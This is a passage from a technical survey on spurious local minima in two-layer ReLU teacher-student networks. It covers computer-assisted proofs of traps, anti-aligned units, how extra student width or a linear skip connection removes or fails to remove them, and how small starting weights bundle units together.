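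The proof needs three numbers at the candidate point: an upper bound $\varepsilon$ on the length of the gradient, a lower bound $\lambda>0$ on the curvature of the loss in every direction, and an upper bound $B$ on the third derivatives nearby. A step of length $t$ in any direction then changes the loss by at least

$$-\varepsilon t+\tfrac12\lambda t^2-\tfrac16Bt^3 .$$

When $\varepsilon$ is tiny, this is positive for some small $t$. The loss is then higher everywhere on a small sphere around the candidate than at the centre, so the lowest point inside the sphere is a local minimum. For six units, the sphere has a radius of about $10^{-7}$ and the loss at the minimum is at least 0.025. Rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic could invalidate the proof, so Safran and Shamir computed the bounds with software that produces digits guaranteed to be correct.

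The local minima above zero loss for orthogonal teachers have strictly positive curvature, so a small change to the teacher only shifts them slightly. When the input dimension is high, random vectors are nearly orthogonal and nearly equal in length, so almost every randomly drawn teacher of these widths also has such minima.

Safran and Shamir tested how often training gets stuck by running gradient descent from 1,000 random starts at each pair of student and teacher widths. When the widths were equal, the share of runs that ended in a verified local minimum above zero loss was 0.3% with six units, 34.6% with ten, 80.3% with fifteen and 94% with twenty. They found no such minima with fewer than six units. Adding one unit to the student cut the rate to 0.1% for a ten-unit teacher and 10.1% for a fifteen-unit teacher, but it was still 49.1% for a nineteen-unit teacher. With two or more extra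 units, no runs got stuck for students of up to 20 units.

The computer-assisted proof also shows that local minima above zero loss remain when the student has one extra unit, for teachers with 8 units and for those with 10 to 19.

### Inside a six-unit trap

Three of the 1,000 six-unit runs got stuck, and all three were in the same trap apart from the labelling of the units. Safran and Shamir print its weights. In components along the six teacher vectors, the first two student units are

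$$w_1=(-0.60,\ 0.22,\ 0.22,\ 0.22,\ 0.22,\ 0.22),\qquad w_2=(0.31,\ 0.99,\ -0.05,\ -0.05,\ -0.05,\ -0.05).$$

Units 3 to 6 look like unit 2, except that the 0.99 is in a different position in each. These five units are therefore each within about 18° of a different teacher vector, while unit 1 is 140° from the remaining one.

The gradient does not turn unit 1 around because of the ReLU identity that allowed units to cancel at zero loss, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\rho)=\mathrm{ReLU}(\rho)-\rho$. When a student unit points exactly opposite to teacher unit 1, its output is off only by the linear term $\rho_1$, the weighted sum in that teacher unit, and the other student units can together supply a linear term.

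They supply it by tilting. If an aligned unit adds $c$ times the first teacher vector to its weights, its output gains about $c\rho_1$ whenever the unit is on, which is half the time. With $M-1$ aligned units and $c=2/(M-1)$, the gains add up to $\rho_1$ on average. They do not match it on every input, because the number of units that are on varies. The mean square of the leftover is $1/(M-1)$, so the loss is about

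$$\frac{1}{2(M-1)},$$

compared with ½ for a flipped unit that gets no help. For $M=6$ this rough estimate gives 0.1. The actual trap does better, at 0.025, because unit 1 also shortens and takes on components along the other teacher vectors.

The printed weights show that the compensation is nearly complete. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\tfrac12z+\tfrac12|z|$, the linear part of the student's output is half the sum of its weight vectors. Along the first teacher vector, that sum is $-0.60+5\times0.31$, or 0.94 before rounding, compared with 1 for the teacher. This linear mismatch accounts for only about 0.0005 of the loss of 0.025. Nearly all the rest of the error comes from the creases, which are slightly out of place because the units have tilted.

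If unit 1 alone turned around to match the correct teacher vector while the others stayed tilted, the student would count much of the linear term twice and the loss would rise above 0.3. The units would have to change together to lower the loss, but every small joint change from this local minimum raises it.

Huang and colleagues found the same compensation at larger widths and based a general description on it. They call a student unit anti-aligned if its overlap with the teacher vector it is paired with is negative, and write $k_1$ for the number of such units. The aligned units adjust until they offset the error from the anti-aligned ones, and the gradient vanishes. Anti-aligned units also appeared in their runs with leaky ReLU, which passes on a small fraction of a negative sum instead of zero. They found none in a few runs with erf units. This fits the explanation, because reversing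 an erf unit reverses its whole output, and tilting the other units modestly cannot make up for that.

### The number of anti-aligned units sets the loss

When Huang and colleagues followed the overlap equations from 10,000 random starts with $K=M=17$, the final losses gathered at a few separate levels, one for each value of $k_1$, rather than spreading over a continuous range.

Within a level, the anti-aligned units are interchangeable with one another, and so are the aligned ones. For $M=17$ the matrices $Q$ and $R$ have 442 separate entries, but this symmetry means that a trap at equal width can be described with only 11 numbers, six for $R$ and five for $Q$. Huang and colleagues set the rates of change of these 11 numbers to zero, solved the equations numerically, and obtained losses that line up with the peaks in the simulations. As $k_1$ grows, fewer aligned units have to provide more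 compensation, and eventually the arrangement becomes unstable. The levels also appear with random teacher vectors in 784, 392 and 196 dimensions, where the peaks broaden as the dimension falls but stay centred on the predicted losses.

Symmetry explains why so few numbers are enough. With an orthogonal teacher, relabelling the teacher vectors in any way and the student units to match doesn't change the loss. A zero-loss student of equal width looks identical after every such relabelling, while the six-unit trap looks identical only after those that leave pair 1 alone and shuffle the other five. Mathematicians write this smaller set as $S_5\times S_1$, where $S_n$ is the set of all reorderings of $n$ things. A trap with $k_1$ anti-aligned units at equal width has the symmetry $S_{M-k_1}\times S_{k_1}$.

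Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, use these symmetry classes to follow a trap as the teacher grows. The weights of the $S_{M-1}\times S_1$ trap at equal width depend on five numbers however large $M$ is, so one can expand those five numbers in powers of $1/\sqrt M$ and read off the loss and the curvature. With one anti-aligned unit, the loss at large $M$ is

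$$\epsilon\approx\Big(\frac12-\frac{2}{\pi^2}\Big)\frac1M\approx\frac{0.297}{M}.$$

The paper prints the decimal ten times too large, next to the correct closed form. The ½ matches the estimate from tilting alone, and the other adjustments reduce it by $2/\pi^2$. This kind of mistake adds less loss when the teacher is larger, because more units help compensate for it.

It is also hard to tell this trap from a zero-loss point by looking only at the curvature of the loss around the trained student. For large $M$, the smallest curvature at the trap approaches $\tfrac14-\tfrac1{2\pi}\approx0.091$, which is also the lower bound at a zero-loss point of equal width.

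Some traps seem not to matter in practice. In one, all the student units point against their teacher vectors, and the loss approaches $\tfrac12-\tfrac1\pi\approx0.18$ as $M$ grows. Arjevani and Field note that gradient descent from random starting weights of the usual size does not reach this trap or others like it.

### What happens when one unit becomes two

A surplus unit helps because it lets the student move in a way the narrower student could not. Suppose we replace one unit of a trapped student, with weight vector $w$, by two units with vectors $\alpha w$ and $(1-\alpha)w$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The output and loss stay the same, and the gradient is still zero. The two units can now move in opposite directions, to $\alpha w+\delta$ and $(1-\alpha)w-\delta$.

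As with ReLU copies near zero loss, the output changes only in a thin wedge of inputs around the crease of $w$, where one unit is on and the other is off. The output can only rise in this wedge, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$ is never less than $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$. The wedge's width and the size of the rise are both proportional to the length of $\delta$, so the average rise is second order in $\delta$ and the average squared rise is only third order.

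To second order, the change in loss depends only on the error the student already had along the crease. The loss falls if the student's output was too low there, because the rise corrects part of the error, and increases if the output was too high. Inputs with large $\delta\cdot x$ count for more because the rise is bigger there, so whether the loss falls or increases can depend on the direction of $\delta$.

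In terms of the Hessian, the curvature of the loss for a single unit's weights is $\tfrac12I+H'$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The $\tfrac12I$ is there because moving a unit changes its output, and it would be there even if the student made no errors. $H'$ comes from the error along the crease. A narrow student can sit in a trap even when $H'$ is negative in some directions, because the $\tfrac12I$ outweighs it. When two halves of a unit move in opposite directions, the $\tfrac12I$ terms cancel, and the loss changes by

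$$\tfrac12\Big(\frac1\alpha+\frac1{1-\alpha}\Big)\,\delta^\top H'\delta .$$

If $\delta^\top H'\delta$ is negative for some $\delta$, splitting this unit turns the local minimum into a saddle. If it is never negative, the split creates no direction in which the loss decreases at second order.

This test comes from *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020). The theorem concerns a student that is no wider than its teacher and sits at a local minimum with positive loss. If the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most $M$, the teacher's total, then splitting at least one of the units produces a saddle, whatever the value of $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$, the new unit has zero weights and the gradient is undefined, but the theorem still guarantees that the point is not a local minimum.

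The proof averages $\delta^\top H'\delta$ over all directions of a $\delta$ of length 1. For student unit $i$ the average is

$$\frac1{2\pi\lVert w_i\rVert}\Big[\sum_{j\ne i}\lVert w_j\rVert\sin\theta_{ij}-\sum_{m}\sin\theta^*_{im}\Big],$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between student units $i$ and $j$, and $\theta^*_{im}$ is the angle between student unit $i$ and teacher unit $m$. Choose the longest student unit. The lengths of the others then add up to at most $M-1$, so the first sum is at most $M-1$. The second sum is at least $M-1$, because $\sin\theta\ge\sin^2\theta$ and the squared cosines of the angles to orthogonal teacher vectors add up to at most 1. The bracket is therefore never positive. It can be zero only if the chosen unit lies exactly along the line of a teacher vector and every other student unit is at right angles to it. An average below zero means that at least one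 direction leads down.

The theorem requires a condition on the lengths that has not been proved for every local minimum. For an arbitrary one, Safran and colleagues can prove only that the lengths add up to at most $KM$, which is far too loose. Their evidence for the tighter bound comes from running gradient descent at every equal width from 6 to 100, with 500 ordinary starts and 100 very large ones at each width. Every minimum they found satisfied the condition, with totals usually just below $M$. They also found a stronger result than the theorem guarantees, which is that $H'$ had a negative direction for every unit in every trap, so it does not matter which unit one splits.

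The six-unit trap is a convenient check. The lengths of its weight vectors add up to 5.98, just under 6. With these weights, the formula gives an average of about −0.05 for the anti-aligned unit and for each of the aligned ones, so the aligned units are as good a way out of the trap as the anti-aligned unit, even though only the anti-aligned unit is wrong.

Huang and colleagues tested the escape directly by placing students at an equal-width trap, with and without an extra inactive unit. They nudged all the weights at random, 20 times for each nudge size, and let gradient descent continue. Students without the extra unit stayed near the trap as long as the nudges were small, but even small nudges sent students with the extra unit away from it.

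### Extra units also change the loss around zero

At equal width, the loss is bowl-shaped near each zero-loss point, but the same opposite movement prevents this in wider students. Safran and colleagues prove that when $K$ exceeds $M$ and all the student's units are active at a zero-loss point, there are settings arbitrarily close to that point where the loss curves downwards in some direction.

The splitting test shows that a wider student's loss can have negative curvature arbitrarily close to a zero-loss solution. If all the student's units are active at that solution, at least two of them share a teacher vector. The error there is zero for every input, so $H'$ is zero. Slightly shortening a unit that copies a different teacher vector makes the output too low on half of the pair's crease. Pushing the pair apart then lowers the loss, however small the shortening.

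This creates no traps, but it makes convergence harder to prove. A standard proof shows that gradient descent converges once it enters a convex region around the solution, but no such region exists here. Safran and colleagues show that two common substitutes for convexity also fail. One requires the gradient's component pointing away from a chosen solution to be at least a fixed proportion of the distance to it. The other, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, requires the squared gradient to be at least proportional to the loss.

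They show that the first substitute holds in most directions. The exceptions are those in which the movements of the copies of each teacher unit add up to zero, which are also the movements that produce the $t^{-3}$ law. For functions with a simplified version of this property, they prove that gradient descent with small random nudges reaches the neighbourhood of a solution. Applying that proof to the ReLU loss itself depends on a conjecture that they checked only numerically.

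### Seventeen teacher units and 10,000 starts

The splitting test shows what happens to a known trap, but it can't be used to predict where a random start will end up. Huang and colleagues measured where random starts ended up for a teacher with 17 units, using 10,000 starts at each student width. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended at zero loss or in each family of traps.

| Anti-aligned units, $k_1$ | $K=17$ | $K=18$ | $K=19$ |
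|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero loss) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The columns for $K=17$ and $K=18$ add up to less than 100% because the table stops at four anti-aligned units and because a few runs had probably not converged. At $K=18$, almost a fifth of the runs are missing from the table.

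One extra unit raises the success rate from about one run in eight to well over half, but its effect differs between families of traps. With the extra unit, no run ended in the family with $k_1=1$, which had caught more than a quarter of the runs at equal width, and Huang and colleagues could find no stable solution of the corresponding equations. The share of runs caught in the family with $k_1=2$ falls from 29.05% to 2.10%, while the share caught in the family with $k_1=4$ rises slightly. With a second extra unit, only about one run in 300 gets stuck.

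The exact percentages deserve some caution because the same paper's table comparing training rules has only 77.50% of gradient-descent runs reaching zero loss at $K=19$. For $K=18$, the paper's other tables give 57.50% and 64.18%. With 10,000 starts, chance explains differences of only about one percentage point, so the runs or the rules for sorting them must have differed.

In Safran and Shamir's earlier experiment, none of the 1,000 runs with the same teacher width and $K=19$ ended in a trap. That is hard to reconcile with a true failure rate of 22.5%, unless the runs that missed zero loss were merely slow, and it fits the figure of 99.63% much better. At $K=18$, 20.9% of their runs ended in verified traps and another 2.4% stopped at points that they could not verify. This leaves about 77% at zero loss, well above any of the three figures from Huang and colleagues. In both studies, one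 extra unit helps a great deal at this width and two help more, but the success rate with one extra unit seems to be sensitive to details of the set-up.

A single extra unit also becomes less reliable as the teacher grows. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, one extra unit raises the success rate from 66.38% to 97.26% for a ten-unit teacher, and from 7.38% to 44.24% for a nineteen-unit teacher. The latter is close to the 45.12% rate for a twelve-unit teacher with no extra unit. At this size, adding one student unit therefore helps about as much as shrinking the teacher by seven units, and the advantage would presumably disappear for a large enough teacher.

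### Traps that need the extra unit

The splitting theorem of Safran and colleagues shows that adding a unit can turn an equal-width trap into a saddle, yet traps remain at $K=18$. These are new arrangements in which the surplus unit does some of the compensating, and they could not form without it. The theorem does not rule them out, because it covers only points made by splitting a unit of a narrower student.

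Safran and Shamir's smallest trap with a surplus unit, for $M=8$ and $K=9$, shows the difference. Seven of its units are close to teacher vectors 1 to 7 and tilt towards the eighth. The other two are

$$w_8=(0.13,\dots,0.13,\ -0.19),\qquad w_9=(0.07,\dots,0.07,\ -0.49),$$

where the first seven components of each are equal. Neither vector is zero, so this is not an eight-unit trap with an idle unit. Nor are they two halves of a split unit, which would be parallel, because the angle between them is about 40°. Both point against teacher vector 8, one at about 120° to it and the other at about 160°. The tilts of the other seven again make up for the missing linear term, with a total of 0.94 along teacher vector 8 where the teacher has 1.

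Arjevani and Field prove that, for large $M$, a trap with the symmetry $S_{M-1}\times S_1$ is still a local minimum when the student has one surplus unit, and becomes a saddle only with two. The nine-unit trap has this symmetry, since one can shuffle pairs 1 to 7 freely. Their result appears to contradict that of Huang and colleagues, who find that traps with $k_1=1$ vanish with one surplus unit.

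Both can be right. Huang and colleagues define $k_1$ as a number of student units, and the nine-unit trap has two student units pointing against the same teacher vector. By that definition, the trap has $k_1=2$ and belongs to a family that survives. This reading is likely but not certain, because in the patterns they write out for $K=M+1$, they list the surplus unit separately from the $k_1$ anti-aligned units.

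Arjevani and Field's calculation also shows how an extra unit weakens a trap without removing it. At large $M$, the loss falls only slightly, from $0.297/M$ at equal width to about $0.267/M$ with one surplus unit, and a second surplus unit barely changes it. The smallest curvature falls much more, from 0.091 to about 0.004 with the first surplus unit. With the second, the curvature is negative in at least $M-2$ independent directions. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, the smallest curvature dropped similarly, from 0.039 at equal width to 0.007 with one surplus unit, averaged over the traps they found for 17 teacher units.

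Such a flat minimum is close to becoming a saddle. Arjevani and Field argue that as a minimum nears this change, many saddles move toward it, and the set of starting points that lead to it shrinks quickly. That would explain why training runs rarely end in these minima even where they still exist.

Huang (2026), in *Mean-Field Analysis of Loss Landscapes in Overparameterized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, examined the loss between traps with the string method, which connects two trapped students by a chain of intermediate ones and then moves the chain downhill in loss. When student and teacher had equal width, the chain between two versions of the same trap still crossed visible barriers. With one extra unit, chains between traps often moved towards zero loss. Huang treats these results as exploratory, but they are consistent with traps becoming shallower and less isolated.

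The number of extra units needed to turn a trap into a saddle depends on the trap's symmetry. One is enough for the most symmetric trap, in which every unit points the wrong way, but the lowest curvature is then only just below zero, at about −0.0075 for large $M$. Traps with the symmetry $S_{M-1}\times S_1$ need two. As the teacher grows, less symmetric traps appear, with two or more opposed teacher vectors, and Arjevani and Field expect that two extra units may not remove all of them.

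With an orthogonal teacher, the number of surplus units that is enough in practice seems to grow with the size of the teacher, though nobody has measured how fast. In Safran and Shamir's runs with one surplus unit, the average loss of the traps fell slowly from 0.021 for eight teacher units to 0.016 for twelve, then jumped to 0.038 for thirteen. The jump suggests that runs had begun to get stuck in a new family of traps, with more opposed teacher vectors. The share of trapped runs then rose from 1.5% for thirteen teacher units to 49.1% for nineteen. With two surplus units, 0.36% of Huang and colleagues' runs stayed trapped, which may be an early sign of the same pattern.

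## Can a trap survive however wide the student is?

The traps described so far occur with orthogonal teachers, and two surplus units were nearly always enough to avoid them. Some other teachers have traps that no number of surplus units removes. Zimmermann and colleagues proved in October 2026 that one teacher with three ReLU units has a spurious local minimum at every student width from three upwards. They found much of the argument with AI systems and checked every proof in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. The theorem is about the population loss with Gaussian inputs, so the leftover error doesn't come from scarce data or noisy labels. Gradient flow that reaches one of these minima stays there, whether the readouts are trainable or fixed at 1.

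### Three units that point the wrong way

The inputs have two components, so each unit's direction is an angle. A ReLU unit's output depends only on this angle and on the unit's mass, which is its readout times the length of its weight vector. The teacher has three units of mass 1, at 0°, 150° and 240°. In the three-unit trap, every student unit points almost directly away from one of the teacher's units.

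| Teacher unit | Opposite direction | Student unit | Student mass | Student's error on its crease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 180° | 190.1° | 1.391 | −0.32 |
| 150° | 330° | 319.9° | 1.000 | −0.15 |
| 240° | 60° | 65.4° | 0.604 | +0.11 |

The unit's crease is here a line through the origin. The last column gives the student's output minus the teacher's, summed over the two points on the crease at distance 1 from the origin. Zimmermann and colleagues give the masses and angles and prove that the loss is positive. The closed-form loss for these weights is about 0.0042, or 0.4% of the loss of a student that always outputs zero.

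The trap is closely related to the earlier exact solution, in which three teacher vectors are 120° apart and the student's are all reversed. Moving the teacher unit at 120° to 150° gives the teacher in the table. This teacher's vectors add up to a vector of length 0.52, so an exactly reversed student now differs from the teacher by a linear function of the input and has a loss of 0.134.

The trapped student removes nearly all of that error by turning its units by 5° to 10° and changing their masses. The remaining linear error contributes about 0.0001 to the total loss of 0.0042. The rest of the loss arises because the student's creases no longer lie on the teacher's. To reach zero loss, every student unit would have to turn by at least 40°, and any small step on the way raises the loss.

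To prove that this is a true minimum, Zimmermann and colleagues adapt Safran and Shamir's computer-assisted method. They draw a box around the printed weights that extends 0.00002 either way in each of the six numbers. Throughout the box, a rescaled version of the loss has a curvature of at least 1/16 in every direction, and its gradient at the centre is below $10^{-9}$. The loss is therefore higher on the surface of the box than at its centre, and the box contains exactly one minimum. That minimum can't have zero loss, because the teacher unit at 0° has a crease that no student unit in the box shares.

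### Copies that add nothing

A student with 100 units can be in the same trap. Splitting the 65° unit into 98 parallel copies whose masses add up to 0.604 leaves the loss unchanged and the gradient at zero, as any such split does. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) also uses copies to extend a three-unit construction to any width. But the wider student might be at a saddle.

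By the splitting test, copying a unit creates a direction in which the loss decreases if the student's output on that unit's crease is too low. The output is too low on the creases of the other two units, but too high on the crease of the 65° unit. Safran and colleagues found no unit whose crease had too high an output in their traps for orthogonal teachers.

Zimmermann and colleagues express the test through a function they call the residual. Let $u_\gamma$ be the vector of length 1 at angle $\gamma$. Then

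$$F(\gamma)=2\pi\,\big\langle\,[f_{\text{student}}(x)-f_{\text{teacher}}(x)]\;\mathrm{ReLU}(u_\gamma\cdot x)\,\big\rangle_x .$$

If a new unit at angle $\gamma$ starts to gain mass, the loss changes at the rate $F(\gamma)/2\pi$. At a critical point, $F$ and its slope are both zero at the angle of every active student unit. At each of these angles, the second derivative of $F$ is twice the error in the last column of the table, which gives about 0.22 for the 65° unit. Zimmermann and colleagues certify that this value exceeds 1/8.

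In their proof, they let the copies drift to slightly different angles and masses, then merge them into one unit with their combined mass, at their mass-weighted average angle. Because $F$ curves upwards around 65°, merging cannot raise the loss. The merged student has three units and is close to the original trap, so its loss is at least 0.0042, and the loss before merging was at least as high. The argument holds for any number of copies.

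With three units, the trap is a single point, apart from the freedom to rescale a unit's readout against its weight vector. With four or more, mass can also move from one copy of a unit to another without changing the loss, so the trap becomes a flat region.

### A silent unit would find a way down

Adding a unit in the right direction would give the student a way out of the flat region. At a critical point the loss equals $-\tfrac{1}{4\pi}\sum_m F(\beta_m)$, where $\beta_m$ are the teacher's angles and all teacher masses are 1. Since the loss is positive, $F$ must be negative at at least one of those angles. In this trap $F$ is about −0.094 at 240°, so a small unit pointing there would lower the loss. The copies all point 175° away from that direction.

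A student with at least four units can therefore leave the trap without ever raising its loss. First, one copy's mass shrinks to zero while another's grows by the same amount. The first copy no longer contributes to the output, so it can rotate to 240° without changing the loss, and there it starts to gain mass. Gradient flow never takes this route, because the gradient is zero along the flat part. SGD could in principle drift along it, and the theorem doesn't cover SGD.

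Zimmermann and colleagues show more generally that a local minimum containing a silent unit must have zero loss. A unit is silent if it has zero mass but still has a direction, as when its readout is zero and its weight vector is not. For ReLU students the result requires at least three input dimensions, and it allows readouts of either sign in both networks.

Suppose $F$ were non-zero at some direction close to the silent unit's. The unit could turn to that direction without changing the loss, then lower the loss by taking on a little mass of the opposite sign to $F$. At a local minimum, $F$ must therefore be zero at all directions near the silent unit's. In three or more dimensions, $F$ is so smooth away from a finite number of directions that if it is zero throughout a patch, it is zero everywhere, and then the loss is zero as well.

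In two dimensions those exceptional directions cut the circle into separate arcs, and the argument does not extend from one arc to the next. Zimmermann and colleagues construct a teacher with five units of mixed sign for which a student consisting of one silent unit is stuck at a positive loss. It is an open question whether this can happen with ReLU units in the plane when all the teacher's masses are positive.

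So the trap persists only because every surplus unit is an active copy, which makes it look hard to reach from an ordinary start. A wide student with random weights has units pointing in all directions, including near 240°, and training would have to gather them all into three directions before they could help reduce the loss. A student that starts very close to the trap presumably stays there, but the theorem does not give the probability of getting that close, and Zimmermann and colleagues note that results of this kind do not imply that a particular training algorithm converges. Ordinary starts also do not reach the fully reversed trap for orthogonal teachers.

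### At most 2M directions

Zimmermann and colleagues prove that in the plane, at any critical point where all the student's masses are positive, and not only at this trap, the student's units point in at most $2M$ distinct directions. They call the number of distinct directions the effective width. If the teacher has three units, a student with 1,000 units therefore has an effective width of at most six wherever gradient flow converges with all masses positive.

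The proof extends the last column of the table to every angle. For each direction, it sums the student's error at the two points that lie at distance 1 from the origin on the crease of a unit pointing that way. At a critical point, this sum, as a function of direction, either is zero throughout the gap between two neighbouring student directions or changes sign at least twice there. Each time the function becomes positive, it has to bend downwards to return to zero. Student units with positive mass can only bend it upwards, so each positive stretch must contain a teacher direction or the opposite of one. If the function is zero throughout a gap, the student direction where the gap begins must lie on a teacher unit's line. There are at most $2M$ such directions.

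The bound is exact for every odd $M \geq 3$. The cancelling arrangement described earlier, for teacher vectors that sum to zero, reaches it when teacher units of mass 2 are at the corners of a regular $M$-sided polygon and student units of mass 1 are at those corners and the points opposite them. This student has $2M$ directions and zero loss, so a high effective width does not mean that training has failed. A low effective width does not guarantee zero loss either.

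A related theorem holds for any input dimension of two or more. At a local minimum where no student mass is negative, every active student unit lies in the space spanned by the teacher's weight vectors. If those vectors lie in a plane, all the active student units lie in that plane too, even with 784 inputs, and the limit of $2M$ directions also applies. A student stuck at such a minimum uses only the part of the input that affects the teacher's output, but still combines it incorrectly.

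### What a linear skip connection changes

Adding a linear skip connection to the student removes traps that extra width cannot. The connection adds a term $b\cdot x$, with trainable weights $b$, that bypasses the hidden units and goes straight to the output. It works because each ReLU unit is the sum of an absolute-value term and a linear term: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\tfrac12|z|+\tfrac12z$.

With Gaussian inputs, errors in the two halves never interact, because one is an even function of the input and the other is odd. The loss of a plain student therefore splits into two parts,

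$$\epsilon_{\text{ReLU}}=\epsilon_{|\cdot|}+\tfrac18\Big\lVert\sum_k v_kw_k-\sum_m v^*_mw^*_m\Big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\epsilon_{|\cdot|}$ is the loss with every ReLU replaced by $\tfrac12|z|$, and lengths are in scaled units as before. In the plain student, the same hidden units have to keep both parts small. In the trap, they keep the linear part small by holding their creases 5° to 10° away from the teacher's.

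A trained skip connection can represent any linear function, so it fits the linear part completely. The hidden units then only have to reduce $\epsilon_{|\cdot|}$, which is the same for a unit and its reversal. For the three-unit teacher, the exactly reversed student is a solution when $b$ equals the sum of the teacher's weight vectors.

Zimmermann and colleagues consider teachers with positive readouts and weight vectors that lie in a plane, though the input can have any number of dimensions. They prove that if the student has a trained skip connection and at least $M$ hidden units, every local minimum with non-negative student readouts has zero loss. A local minimum where some student readouts are negative could still have positive loss.

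For a student wider than its teacher, the proof is a counting argument. Flipping the sign of a weight vector doesn't change the output of a $|z|$ unit, so only the line through the vector matters. As a function of the line's angle, the residual obeys the equation for a thin elastic ring bent by point forces, with student units pushing one way and teacher units the other. Zimmermann and colleagues deduce from this that at a spurious local minimum, every gap between neighbouring student lines would have to contain a teacher line, so the student could have no more than $M$ distinct lines. A student with surplus units would then need two units on the same line, but the residual there curves downwards, so turning those two apart would lower the loss. For students of equal width, they need a separate argument, in which they write down a descent direction explicitly and leave most of the trigonometry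 to Lean.

They conjecture that the result also holds when the teacher's vectors don't lie in a plane, but their proof relies on the order of lines around a circle, and they know of no substitute for it in higher dimensions. They also extend a weaker form of the planar result to finite datasets with noiseless labels. Given enough representative inputs, any point with non-negative readouts whose training loss is the lowest within a fixed distance has zero training loss. Local minima that are lowest only within a smaller distance may still be spurious.

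### Small starting weights bundle the units together

The trap requires the wide student's units to have collapsed into a few directions. Training can cause this collapse by itself if the starting weights are small. Boursier and Flammarion (2024) analyse this in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, for ReLU students with two trainable layers under gradient flow.

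At the start, the student's output is close to zero, so the error on each example is just minus its label. Each unit then moves as though the others did not exist. Its direction turns at a rate that does not depend on how small the weights are, while its size grows exponentially from a tiny value and needs a time proportional to the logarithm of the starting scale to become noticeable. With a small enough start, the units finish turning before they have grown. Where they turn depends on

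$$G(u)=\big\langle\,y\;\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x)\,\big\rangle ,$$

the average over the training examples of the label $y$ times the output of a unit with direction $u$. Units with positive readouts turn towards local maxima of $G$, and those with negative readouts towards local minima. On the population loss, $G$ is $-F/2\pi$ for a silent student, so it measures how useful a first unit in each direction would be.

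There are usually few such directions. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a survey, shows a two-layer ReLU network whose units point in only three directions after 3,000 steps of gradient descent. Boursier and Flammarion prove that units align in this way if the starting scale is below a threshold that depends on the data but not on the width. They assume that $G$ has no saddle points and that each readout starts at least as large as its unit's weight vector. The second assumption keeps the readouts' signs fixed. A few units may start pointing almost exactly the wrong way and turn too slowly to align.

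The three-unit teacher shows that early alignment alone can delay learning without trapping the student. On the population loss, its $G$ has a single maximum, at about 198°, a direction in which no teacher unit points. All the student units with positive readouts first turn towards this direction, however many there are. But a student with a single active direction outputs zero along its own crease, where this teacher's output is positive. The aligned units can therefore lower the loss by spreading apart.

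### Three data points that no width can fit

With a finite training set, a bundle can be permanent. In Boursier and Flammarion's example, the three training inputs are −1, 0 and 1, apart from small adjustments, with a constant second component that acts as a bias. The labels are 1, 0 and 1. Two ReLU units can fit these points, one for each arm of the V they form. But from a small initialization, a student of any width converges to the least-squares straight line, which is nearly flat at a height of 2/3. The loss (half the mean squared error) stays at about 1/9.

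Here $G$ has a single maximum, in a direction where a unit is active on all three points. Once the units with positive readouts have aligned with it, each of them is linear on the training data. None of the three points falls between the creases of two such units, so nothing pushes the units apart. With the population loss, some inputs would always fall between the creases of two slightly different units, and separating the units would lower the loss. Boursier and Flammarion also show that adding a unit with a negative readout to the fitted line raises the training loss, whatever the unit's direction.

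The result holds for a range of points around these three, so it does not depend on a coincidence in the data. It also holds at infinite width, where the guarantees of convergence require a smooth activation function or infinitely many data points. Training ends in this trap from every sufficiently small start of the prescribed kind, whereas the result for the three-unit trap does not specify which starts lead to it.

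### When the unfitted part is noise

The same bundling can help when the labels are noisy. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024; presented at ICML 2025) studies labels that are a linear function of the input plus random noise. Two ReLU units with opposite readouts can represent the linear function, but a very wide student could also fit the noise in every training label. The paper proves that if the number of examples $n$ is above order $N^3\log N$, where $N$ is the number of inputs, a student with small starting weights does not fit all the noise, however wide it is. It converges to a sum of two ReLU units, each fitted by least squares to half of the data.

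The optimisation threshold is the number of examples at which students stop fitting the training set. Above it, training ends at a spurious local minimum of the training loss, where only the label noise remains unfitted. The student's error against the noiseless linear function shrinks in proportion to $N/n$. The student therefore has a positive training loss but a population loss close to zero.

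The theorem needs strong assumptions. The inputs must be symmetric about the origin, with nearly equal variance in every direction. None may be nearly perpendicular to the true linear direction, which rules out Gaussian inputs. Each readout must also start at least twice as large as its unit's weight vector.

Boursier and Flammarion ran experiments without the ban on inputs near a right angle or the condition on the readouts. They used SGD to train students with 10,000 units on a fixed training set of Gaussian inputs with five components, with noise of variance 0.09. With 500 examples, the students fitted the noise. Beyond about 3,000 examples, they ended close to the least-squares solution, even though they had 60,000 weights. The share of units within about 26° of the least-squares line rose from 31% at 500 examples to 91% at 5,000. The remaining units fitted a little of the noise.

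Large steps could also have kept SGD from settling at zero training loss. To test this, Boursier and Flammarion continued one run with 8,000 examples while lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to about $10^{-8}$. The training loss stayed near 0.082, so large steps were not the cause. With ten input components, students stopped fitting the training set at around 10,000 examples and came close to least squares only at around 80,000, so the threshold does rise steeply with dimension.

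Extra hidden units can help even when two directions are enough. In *When Both Layers Learn*, Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026) trained ReLU students on a linear target and found that those with exactly two hidden units did not consistently reach zero loss. A two-unit student needs one positive and one negative readout, but random initialization gives both the same sign half the time. With ten units, the chance that all the readouts have the same sign is 1 in 512.

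Boursier and Flammarion also tried a teacher with five ReLU units in random directions, again with noisy labels and 10,000 student units. From around 2,000 training examples, the students no longer fit the training set completely. By about 17,000, both the training loss and the test loss were close to the noise level. For that teacher, small starting weights did not leave the student with a large error beyond the noise, although a population loss of a few thousandths, like that of the three-unit trap, would be hard to detect against noise of 0.09.

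## When is extra width guaranteed to be enough?

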